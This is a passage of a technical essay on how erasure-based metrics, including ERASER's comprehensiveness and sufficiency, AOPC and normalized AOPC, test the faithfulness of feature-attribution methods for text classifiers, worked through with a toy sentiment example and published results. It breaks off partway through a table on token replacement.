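# Recursive ROAR, Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency as Faithfulness Metrics for Feature Attribution

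## What an attribution claims, and how erasure tests it

Feature attribution methods, also called importance measures, explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For example, if a neural network outputs the probability that a film review is positive, an importance measure gives each word a number for its part in that probability. For an image, each pixel gets a number, and people usually view the numbers as a heat map laid over the picture.

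Developers use such scores to find out what a network has learned. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, scored the words of questions for a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. They also applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. A specialist might use the resulting heat map to decide how far to trust the grade, and if the heat map is wrong about the network, the specialist is worse off than without one. Researchers therefore want to test importance measures, and many of their tests use erasure, which means removing the features with the highest scores and seeing what happens to the model.

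### Faithful or merely plausible

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

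They also made up a system to show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and they would make better decisions. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

Comparison with human annotations has the same problem. *ERASER* is a benchmark of text datasets in which annotators marked the evidence for each label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) used it to measure how well a model's highlights agree with the annotators' marks, but were clear that agreement does not establish that the model relied on those words. Such comparisons can also penalize an accurate attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues' scores for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly picked out pixels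 on the leaf as well as on the insect. A test that rewards only pixels inside a box around the butterfly would mark this down, even if the network uses the leaf.

Importance scores usually can't be checked against a right answer, because people need them when they don't know which words a network used. Intuition about language doesn't help much either, because a word's importance depends on the model. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words from film-review sentences and measured the effect on three sentiment models. "Greatest" had an importance score of 9.46 for a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions) and 0.74 for a simpler recurrent network.

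Researchers have tested importance measures against known explanations, either by building an artificial task whose explanation is known or by planting a misleading cue in real data and checking whether the measures found it (reviewed in Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*). These tests are sound for the models trained on the artificial or altered data. But the planted-cue experiments also suggested that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so it is hard to generalize the results to models people actually want to use.

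The right attribution can be unclear even when the whole function is known. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which outputs the smaller of its two inputs, rises from 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0 to 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gives x₁ all the credit for this increase because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole straight path between the two points. Shapley–Shubik, a rule from economics, averages over the orders in which the inputs could be changed from 0 to their final values, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". That seems right, so anyone designing a faithfulness test has to specify what the scores should predict before judging whether they are any good.

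### Four importance measures

Four measures recur in the experiments on text, and all of them represent the input in the same way. A sentence of T tokens (words, word pieces or punctuation marks) is a table x with T rows and one column for each of the V entries in the model's vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its token and 0 everywhere else. The model's output for class y is written f(x)_y, and is either the probability or the raw score from which it is computed.

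**Gradient.** The score of token t is the length of the vector of partial derivatives in its row:

$$s_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f(x)_y \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \left( \frac{\partial f(x)_y}{\partial x_{t,v}} \right)^2 }$$

A large value means that small changes at that position would change the output a lot. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including words that are not at position t, so the score measures how sensitive the model is to the position, not how much the word there raised the output. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes the same criticism for images, arguing that partial derivatives show what change would make a picture more or less like a car, not what in the picture is evidence of a car.

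**Input times gradient.** Multiplying the table x by its gradient, entry by entry, wipes out every column except that of the word actually present. If w_t is that word, the score is

$$s_t = \frac{\partial f(x)_y}{\partial x_{t,w_t}}$$

In a linear model, gradient × input is the coefficient times the feature's value, which practitioners already look at. In a neural network, it shares a weakness of the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient methods give x a score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. The slope can similarly be close to zero when a classifier is already nearly certain.

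**Integrated gradients.** The cure is to collect gradients along the way from a baseline b, an input meant to contain no signal, to the real input x. The path is a straight line, and in practice a sum over k equally spaced steps replaces the integral:

$$IG(x) = (x - b) \odot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla f\left(b + \tfrac{i}{k}(x-b)\right)_y$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With the exact integral, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In the flat example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

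If we take the slope at the corner as zero, the sum for this toy function is 0.90 with 20 steps, 0.96 with 50 and 0.993 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advised developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

The baseline also matters. For text, it is usually a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues defended this choice, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents a word with no importance. They also proved that integrated gradients is the only method of its class that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, objects that such proofs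 fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs help rule out badly behaved methods, but they don't show that the scores match what a particular network used.

**Leave-one-out.** Delete or mask one token, run the model again, and record the fall:

$$s_t = f(x)_y - f(x_{\setminus t})_y$$

where $x_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence without token t. Li and colleagues' version took the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label; later work mostly uses the plain difference above.

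| Measure | Model passes for one explanation | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 1 forward, 1 backward | absolute only |
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | signed and absolute |
| Integrated gradients, k steps | k forward, k backward | signed and absolute |
| Leave-one-out, T tokens | T + 1 forward | signed and absolute |

Whether leave-one-out or integrated gradients takes more computation depends on the length of the text. For a sentence of ten tokens, leave-one-out takes 11 forward passes, far fewer than integrated gradients with 50 steps. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) also uses medical records, which average 2,267 tokens in one dataset. Leave-one-out would need more than two thousand passes for a record of that length.

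### Evidence for and evidence against

A signed measure separates features that support the class from features that count against it, while an absolute measure keeps only the size of the effect. The gradient measure has no signed variant because it uses the L2 norm, which is never negative. Researchers can use the other measures with or without the sign.

Negative scores are common and mark words that count against the label. Li and colleagues found that erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made their model better at recognising the review as strongly positive, giving the word a score of −0.82. Ranking by absolute value would put "bonehead" near the top, alongside words that supported the positive label. Erasing the top-ranked words would then remove evidence both for and against the label, and the two effects would partly cancel. A signed ranking puts the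 supporting words first, so erasing from the top can push the model all the way to the opposite label.

This gives signed measures an advantage in erasure tests that has little to do with how well they explain the model, and Madsen and colleagues let readers decide whether comparing signed and unsigned measures is fair. They also note that papers often omit which variant they used, so readers can find out only by checking the code. A sign also needs a reference point to have a definite meaning. For integrated gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) bases that meaning on completeness, so a negative score is a negative share of the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

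### Two words that back each other up

The 2021 paper by Madsen and colleagues illustrates its method with the text "The movie is great . I really liked it ." The running example below uses the same ten tokens, with invented probabilities for an imaginary sentiment classifier.

| What the classifier receives | P(positive) |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 0.95 |
| Without "great" | 0.90 |
| Without "liked" | 0.91 |
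| Without "great" and "liked" | 0.50 |
| Only "great" | 0.92 |
| Only "great" and "liked" | 0.94 |
| Only "movie" | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives "great" a score of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and "liked" a score of 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04, so both look unimportant. But erasing both words lowers the probability by 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, five times the sum of their separate scores, and leaves the classifier at chance. The separate scores are small because either word keeps the probability high when the other is erased.

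Removing "great" lowers the classifier's score by 0.05 if "liked" is present. If "liked" has already been removed, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.50, a drop of 0.41. Averaging over the two orders of removal, as Shapley–Shubik does, gives 0.23 for "great" and 0.22 for "liked", which add up to the 0.45 drop from removing both. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out gives 0.05 for "great" because it removes each word while the other is still present.

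### The erasure premise

In a 2017 paper, Samek and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. The premise is that erasing important features should lower the model's score more than erasing the same number of random ones. They ranked the regions of an image by a heat map, replaced 9 × 9 blocks of pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how far the classifier's score fell after each step. They tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets, replacing up to 100 blocks, or 15.7 percent of the image, and compared the results with those from replacing blocks in random order.

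A popular method can fail this test. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, gradient-based heat maps did worse than the random order. With the same classifier, they did better than random on photographs from MIT Places, at least for the first blocks. Samek and colleagues' explanation was that the classifier had been trained on MIT Places, so its derivatives were less trustworthy on pictures from elsewhere.

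The premise holds in the running example. "Great" and "liked" alone already give 0.94, so the other eight tokens hardly matter and we can treat their effect as zero. Of the 45 possible pairs of tokens, one contains both sentiment words, and erasing it lowers the classifier's output by 0.45. Erasing any of the eight pairs with "great" but not "liked" lowers it by 0.05, and erasing any of the eight with "liked" but not "great" lowers it by 0.04. Erasing a random pair therefore lowers the output by 0.026 on average. If a measure ranks "great" and "liked" highest, erasing its top two tokens lowers the output by 0.45, about 17 times as much.

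Later metrics build on this premise. DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness measures how the predicted class's probability changes when the marked words are removed, and their sufficiency measures how it changes when only those words are kept. Other researchers erase features from the whole dataset and retrain the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that two such criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. All these metrics rely on assumptions that the premise leaves unstated.

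Erasure tests assume that erasure removes information and does nothing else. A fall in the score is meant to show that evidence has gone missing, but it could also mean that the model has never seen anything like the damaged input. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to the image test in 2017. They turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that distinguished between a bad importance measure, a misbehaving model and an artefact of the damage. The same problem arises with text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) points out that removing "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great", which is no longer grammatical. Leave-one-out is also affected, since it is itself a small erasure test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require both that the scores predict what happens when someone alters the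 input and that the model has trained on inputs altered in that way.

Erasure tests also assume that a single ranking makes sense, so that one can work down the list from the top. Jacovi and Goldberg traced this to what they called the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They reported it as common practice but declined to endorse it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) argues that without such an assumption, a researcher would have to report a different map for each number of features. In the running example, the contributions are far from independent. Leave-one-out would rank any token whose removal caused a drop of 0.06 above both "great" and "liked", even if removing it caused no further drop once those two were gone. Some researchers also use leave-one-out to evaluate other measures. *Faithfulness and the Notion of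 Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses correlation with leave-one-out scores as one of its comparison metrics, but acknowledges that those scores represent individual importance only under the linearity assumption.

Finally, for the random baseline to be fair, random erasure should do the same kind of damage as targeted erasure and differ only in which features it hits. Samek and colleagues partly ensured this by using blocks of one size for both, but a heat map may still pick adjacent blocks where a random order scatters them. The baseline also depends on the data. In cluttered scenes, where there is evidence almost everywhere, random erasure does a lot of harm by itself, so even a good heat map has little room to beat it. Beating random erasure is also a weak test. Suppose a measure ranks "great" first and "movie" second, and misses "liked" entirely. Erasing its top two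 tokens lowers the classifier's output by 0.05, about twice the 0.026 for a random pair, so the measure passes even though it found only one of the two words that mattered.

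## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Someone who says that a few words explain a prediction may mean that the model needed those words, or that those words would have been enough by themselves. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues gave each claim its own metric. Let m(x)_j be the probability that model m gives to class j for text x, where j is the class it predicts for the whole text. Let r be the set of words that supposedly explains the prediction, which researchers call a rationale. Then

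$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here x∖r is the text without the rationale, and m(r) is the model's output for the rationale alone. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words that led to the prediction should lower the probability of the predicted class. It should also have low sufficiency, because those words alone should give the same probability as the full text. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a high score means the rationale is insufficient. Both metrics use the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong, so a faithful explanation of a mistake can still score well.

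In the running example, the classifier gives the whole review a probability of 0.95. The rationale {great} has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03. The rationale {great, liked} has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. Adding "liked" makes comprehensiveness nine times as high but hardly changes sufficiency, which was already good.

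### Why the two scores come apart

"Great" alone is sufficient but not comprehensive because "liked" provides redundant evidence.

Evidence that works only in combination has the opposite effect. Suppose a model judges whether "The dog is asleep" and "The dog is running" contradict each other. It gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95, but only 0.50 if either "asleep" or "running" is missing. The rationale {asleep} then has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, the best possible here, and a sufficiency of 0.45, which is as bad as keeping no words.

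Both patterns occur in real data. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the metrics to words marked by human annotators. In one Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, the annotators had marked only one. That attack alone was enough for the model's prediction, but deleting it lowered the probability by only 0.001. In another example, the sentences described a man who "sits" on a couch and a man "laying" on it, and annotators marked those two words. Deleting them lowered the probability by 0.999, but keeping only them lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attributed the second result to the model's failure to learn that the two words settle the question.

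The two metrics can also disagree about which of two rationales is better. Suppose a model's score of 1.0 consists of 0.7 that either of two words can supply and 0.3 that depends on a third word. Keeping only one of the first two words lowers the score by 0.3, and deleting it leaves the score unchanged. Keeping only the third word lowers the score by 0.7, and deleting it lowers the score by 0.3. Sufficiency therefore ranks either of the redundant words above the third, while comprehensiveness ranks the third word higher. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* concludes from such reversals that the choice of metric partly determines which explanation is judged better.

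A single pair of scores doesn't show why a rationale did well or badly. A rationale consisting of the entire text has perfect sufficiency and comprehensiveness as high as deleting everything can make it, but it explains nothing. Carton and colleagues therefore dropped random words from the rationale and measured how quickly each score worsened. If the words are redundant, sufficiency worsens slowly and comprehensiveness quickly. For example, dropping "liked" from {great, liked} raises sufficiency only from 0.01 to 0.03 but lowers comprehensiveness from 0.45 to 0.05. If the words matter only in combination, sufficiency worsens quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. If many of the words are irrelevant, both worsen slowly. Human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks mostly showed the redundant pattern, while those for tasks that compare a text with a claim or a question showed more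 dependence between words.

### Negative scores

Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident in its prediction when the rationale was removed. DeYoung and colleagues wrote that this would be counter-intuitive if the rationale were the reason for the prediction. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, takes it as a sign that the attribution may be unfaithful.

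That reading is right for a signed measure, which is supposed to rank supporting evidence first, but it can be wrong for an absolute measure. Erasing "bonehead" made Li and colleagues' model more confident, so an absolute measure that correctly ranked the word as influential would get a negative score for it.

A negative sufficiency score means that the rationale alone gives a higher probability than the full text. Lower is better, so this counts as an excellent result. The score is deserved if the deleted words were evidence against the class, but the model might instead be overconfident on short fragments. Carton and colleagues avoided negative values by treating any rise in probability as zero. They argued that no rationale should count as more than fully sufficient, and reported similar trends without this step.

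### Turning a ranking into a set

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed on a set of words, but an importance measure gives every word a score. One solution is to take the k highest-scoring words. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Carton and colleagues count an average of about 82 tokens for film reviews and 5 for e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from, contradict or be neutral towards the other.

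This takes little compute, since each metric needs only one extra run of the model per text. It also makes a test of faithfulness depend on how many words people mark, though a model may use many more words than a person would mark, or fewer. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, add that k is hard to choose when a dataset has no human rationales, and that scores can't be compared across datasets when k varies between them.

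The alternative is to try several values of k and average. DeYoung and colleagues adapted this from Samek and colleagues' image test and kept the name "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. They erased the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn. If B is the set of these five bins and r_k is the set of tokens up to and including bin k, the formula is

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

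The sum has six terms because it starts at k = 0, where r_k is empty. For comprehensiveness, this means deleting nothing, so the first term is always zero and the result is five-sixths of the average of the other five terms. For sufficiency, it means keeping nothing, so the first term is the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for an empty one. DeYoung and colleagues said only that sufficiency is defined analogously, but Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, wrote out both sums and started the one for sufficiency from the empty string. The k = 0 term is the same for every importance measure on a given model and text, so including it changes the scores but not which measure scores best.

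Suppose a measure ranks "great" first and "liked" second in the ten-token review. The bins contain 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 tokens, so the first two need rounding to whole numbers. As before, the other eight tokens have no effect.

| Bin | Tokens erased, rounding up | Fall | Tokens erased, rounding down | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
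| 10% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Sum | | 1.05 | | 0.95 |
| Sum ÷ 6 | | **0.175** | | **0.158** |

Rounding matters more for sufficiency. If the classifier gives 0.50 for an empty text, the terms when rounding up are 0.45, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and their average is 0.093. When rounding down, the 1 and 5 percent bins are empty too, so each contributes 0.45 instead of 0.03. The average rises to 0.233, which makes the same ranking look two and a half times worse. This also happens in real data. Texts in e-SNLI average 16 tokens, so 1 percent and 5 percent are both less than one token. In film reviews, which average 774 tokens, 1 percent is about eight tokens, so rounding hardly matters.

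Later papers have changed other parts of the calculation. Zhou and Shah remove one token at a time until none are left, so their average covers every length. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) erases one to five tokens from short texts, divides by the number of bins without adding one, and replaces probabilities with their logarithms. On a log scale, a fall from 0.95 to 0.50 counts as 0.64 instead of 0.45, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.01 counts as 4.55 instead of 0.94, so a few extreme texts can dominate the average. These papers all report "comprehensiveness", but one can't compare their numbers without checking the formulas.

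### ERASER's results

ERASER combines seven existing datasets, whose average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in a collection of articles on clinical trials. The tasks include sentiment analysis, fact checking, reading comprehension and commonsense questions. The original annotators had not always marked all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive annotations for parts of three datasets.

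Some of the systems they tested choose a snippet first and then predict from the snippet alone. DeYoung and colleagues regarded these as faithful by construction and measured only how well the snippets agreed with human marks. They used AOPC for models that see the whole text, and compared the gradient with two other ways of scoring its tokens:

- Attention takes the weights that the model itself uses to combine its representations of the tokens.
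- LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs.

They also gave tokens random scores, averaging over ten runs. These are the results for a model that combined BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, with an LSTM:

| Scores from | Film reviews: comprehensiveness ↑ | Film reviews: sufficiency ↓ | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness ↑ | e-SNLI: sufficiency ↓ |
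|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on all four counts. On e-SNLI, its comprehensiveness was more than twice the gradient's and four times that of attention. The test's design may have favored LIME somewhat, because LIME bases its scores on how the model's output changes when the text is altered, and the metrics evaluate those scores in the same way.

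On e-SNLI, attention's comprehensiveness is slightly better than random, which on its own would suggest that attention carries a little information about what the model used. But its sufficiency is clearly worse than random, at 0.583 against 0.487, so by that metric alone, randomly chosen words would be preferable.

Ranking the methods by agreement with human annotators gives yet another order. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the annotators' marks and LIME agreed worst, barely better than random. If the erasure metrics do measure faithfulness, this shows that plausibility and faithfulness can differ. On e-SNLI, LIME ranked first on both human agreement and the erasure metrics.

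The choice of bins partly explains why random sufficiency on e-SNLI is so much worse than random comprehensiveness. The model always gets at least half of the text in the comprehensiveness test, and usually most of it, but it never gets more than half in the sufficiency test and often gets only a word or two. Zhou and Shah's version, which covers every length from the full text to none of it, gives random scores a comprehensiveness of 0.218 and a sufficiency of 0.212. ERASER's sufficiency therefore depends heavily on how a model handles fragments. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) warns that fragments may be out-of-distribution, and the score also depends on what replaces the missing words.

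DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their metrics were the best, and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question. They described their leaderboard as a "results board" that does not favor any one metric, and released the test sets publicly partly because they thought the choice of metrics was unsettled. They also reported random scores as a reference point because the metrics depend on the underlying model. On the clinical-trial articles, for instance, a weaker model with an F1 score of 0.429 gave comprehensiveness scores between −0.002 and 0.046 for all four rankings. It's hard to tell good explanations from bad ones when the model has barely learned the task.

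### Why raw scores don't compare across models

Suppose that LIME gets a comprehensiveness of 0.187 on one model and 0.437 on another. The scores may differ because their possible ranges differ between the models, even if the second model is no easier to explain. The limits of each range depend on what the model outputs when the input contains no evidence and how it combines the evidence when there is some.

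Carton and colleagues dealt with the first. A model that detects personal attacks will probably answer "no attack" for an empty comment. Any rationale for "no attack", even an empty one, then looks sufficient, and no rationale can look comprehensive. In one such case, the annotators' rationale was empty, and the model's probability fell by only 0.029 when the model was given just that rationale.

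Their correction uses the "null difference", the fall in probability from the full text to an empty one, with negative values again set to zero. If N is the null difference, their normalized scores amount to

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j)}{N}$$

$$\text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; m(x)_j - m(r)_j)}{N}$$

Carton and colleagues then clip both scores to between 0 and 1. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency. In the running example, N is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 if the classifier gives 0.50 for an empty text. The rationale {great} gets a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.11 and a normalized sufficiency of 0.93, and {great, liked} gets 1.00 and 0.98.

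In Carton and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, short or empty rationales for "no attack" had looked more sufficient than the rationales for actual attacks. After normalization, they scored barely better than an empty input. In a fact-checking dataset, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter much more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalization removed most of this difference. The gap between positive and negative film reviews remained, so the model's default answer could not explain it.

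The correction is unreliable when the model gives similar probabilities for the full and empty texts. If these are 0.95 and 0.94, a fall of 0.005 counts as half the possible fall, so small fluctuations produce large scores. Other normalizations don't fix the problem that this correction fixes. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the original probability, which would give {great, liked} a score of only 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47, even though removing those words leaves the classifier with no evidence.

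Carton and colleagues also found that scores vary between models and during training. Human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest on five of six datasets, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate model overall. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores kept fluctuating. A fall in probability also doesn't always reduce accuracy. When RoBERTa received only the human rationales, its accuracy dropped significantly on e-SNLI but rose on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset.

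### Normalized AOPC

The null difference can't correct for the way a model combines its evidence. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) showed this with four functions of four binary inputs. Each function outputs 1 when every input is 1 and 0 when every input is 0, so the null difference is 1 for all four and Carton and colleagues' normalization would change nothing.

Edin and colleagues erase one input at a time and average the drops over the four steps, excluding k = 0. For sufficiency, they erase inputs from least to most important. The best possible comprehensiveness is therefore the highest AOPC over all orderings, and the best possible sufficiency is the lowest.

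| Function | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the first function, the best order is x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃, which gives cumulative falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with an average of 0.75. For the second, the best order starts with x₃ and gives 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 0.90. Both functions are linear, so we know the right attributions exactly, yet these attributions score higher on the second function because it relies on fewer inputs.

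Redundancy and joint dependence limit the scores of the last two functions. With "or", erasing x₁ has no effect while x₂ remains, so the best ordering scores only 0.60. With "and", erasing either input of a pair removes the pair's whole contribution, so the worst ordering scores 0.65. The worst possible explanation of the last function therefore has higher comprehensiveness than the best possible explanation of the third.

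Edin and colleagues' solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering could reach for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

(The displayed equation in their paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which looks like a misprint, since their algorithm subtracts the lowest.) The correct attributions for both linear functions now get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

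Finding the two limits takes a lot of computation. A text with ten tokens has 3,628,800 possible orderings, so an exhaustive search is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues used beam search, which builds orderings one token at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. This takes about BN² runs of the model for N tokens. With B = 5 and 100 tokens, BERT needs 50,000 runs, which take about a minute on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A beam of five was enough for most datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspected that models trained on AG-News use words that have to be erased together, which a narrow search would miss, but they didn't test this.

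Zhou and Shah had already used a similar search to find out how high the scores could go. For a RoBERTa sentiment model on sentences averaging 19 words, the best ordering they found had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for random scores. LIME's score is therefore close to the best they found, even though the scale seems to run to 1. One problem with such a ceiling is that a search may find orderings that exploit the model's reactions to damaged text.

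### How far normalization changes the rankings

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight attribution methods and five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

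They then ranked the models, and separately the attribution methods, before and after normalization. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is unchanged and 0 if half the pairs swap places.

| Dataset | Models: comp. | Models: suff. | Methods: comp. | Methods: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
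| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The correlation of 0.25 for comprehensiveness on AG-News means that about three in eight pairs of models swapped order. For sufficiency on Yelp and SST-2, more than one in four pairs did. The comprehensiveness ranking on IMDB barely changed, so normalization doesn't always reverse a comparison, but there was no way to know which comparisons it would reverse without doing the calculation.

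The rankings of attribution methods were more stable, and Edin and colleagues say researchers can skip normalization when comparing methods on a single model. I expect this is roughly but not exactly right.

On SNLI, a correlation of 0.81 means that about one pair of methods in ten changed order. For sufficiency on that dataset, the ranking of methods changed while the ranking of models did not. Normalization can reorder methods because each text has its own limits, and dividing by them gives more weight to texts on which the scores have little room to vary. A method that does well on those texts moves up in the ranking. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out a need for normalization within one model.

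Comparisons between models are still common. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC across models, some of them to claim that a new training method made models easier to explain. They argue that scores need to be normalized even for comparisons between two models with the same architecture and training data but different random initializations. The same would apply to comparisons between a language model and a pruned version of it, as in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*.

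Carton and colleagues' normalization remains in use, for example in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which evaluates explanations of predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, used it and also divided each score by the score for random rankings, so that anything above 1 is better than chance. In French, attribution methods averaged 1.51 for comprehensiveness on a RoBERTa model trained only on French and 1.06 on the multilingual XLM-R. But the average was 1.10 for both models under a softer version of the metric, which perturbs every token in proportion to its importance score instead of deleting some and keeping the rest. Zhao and Aletras traced the disparity partly to the way the models split words into tokens.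 If XLM-R spreads its evidence over more tokens, its highest reachable comprehensiveness may be lower, and neither the null difference nor the random baseline would correct for that.

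## How the replacement for an erased token changes the score

The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat x∖r, the text without the rationale, as if there were only one such text. But researchers have to choose what replaces the erased words, and this choice can change which importance measure looks best.

### What each replacement leaves behind

Deleting "great" from "The movie is great . I really liked it ." leaves nine tokens and moves every token after the gap one position earlier. It also leaves an ungrammatical first sentence, "The movie is .". Deletion can also produce a fluent text with a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "The film is not good" leaves "The film is good", so the model's output now reflects an opinion the reviewer didn't express.

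The alternatives keep the remaining words in their places, but each has side effects of its own:

| Replacement | What the model finds in the gap | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A symbol that marks a missing word | Shows the model that something is missing |
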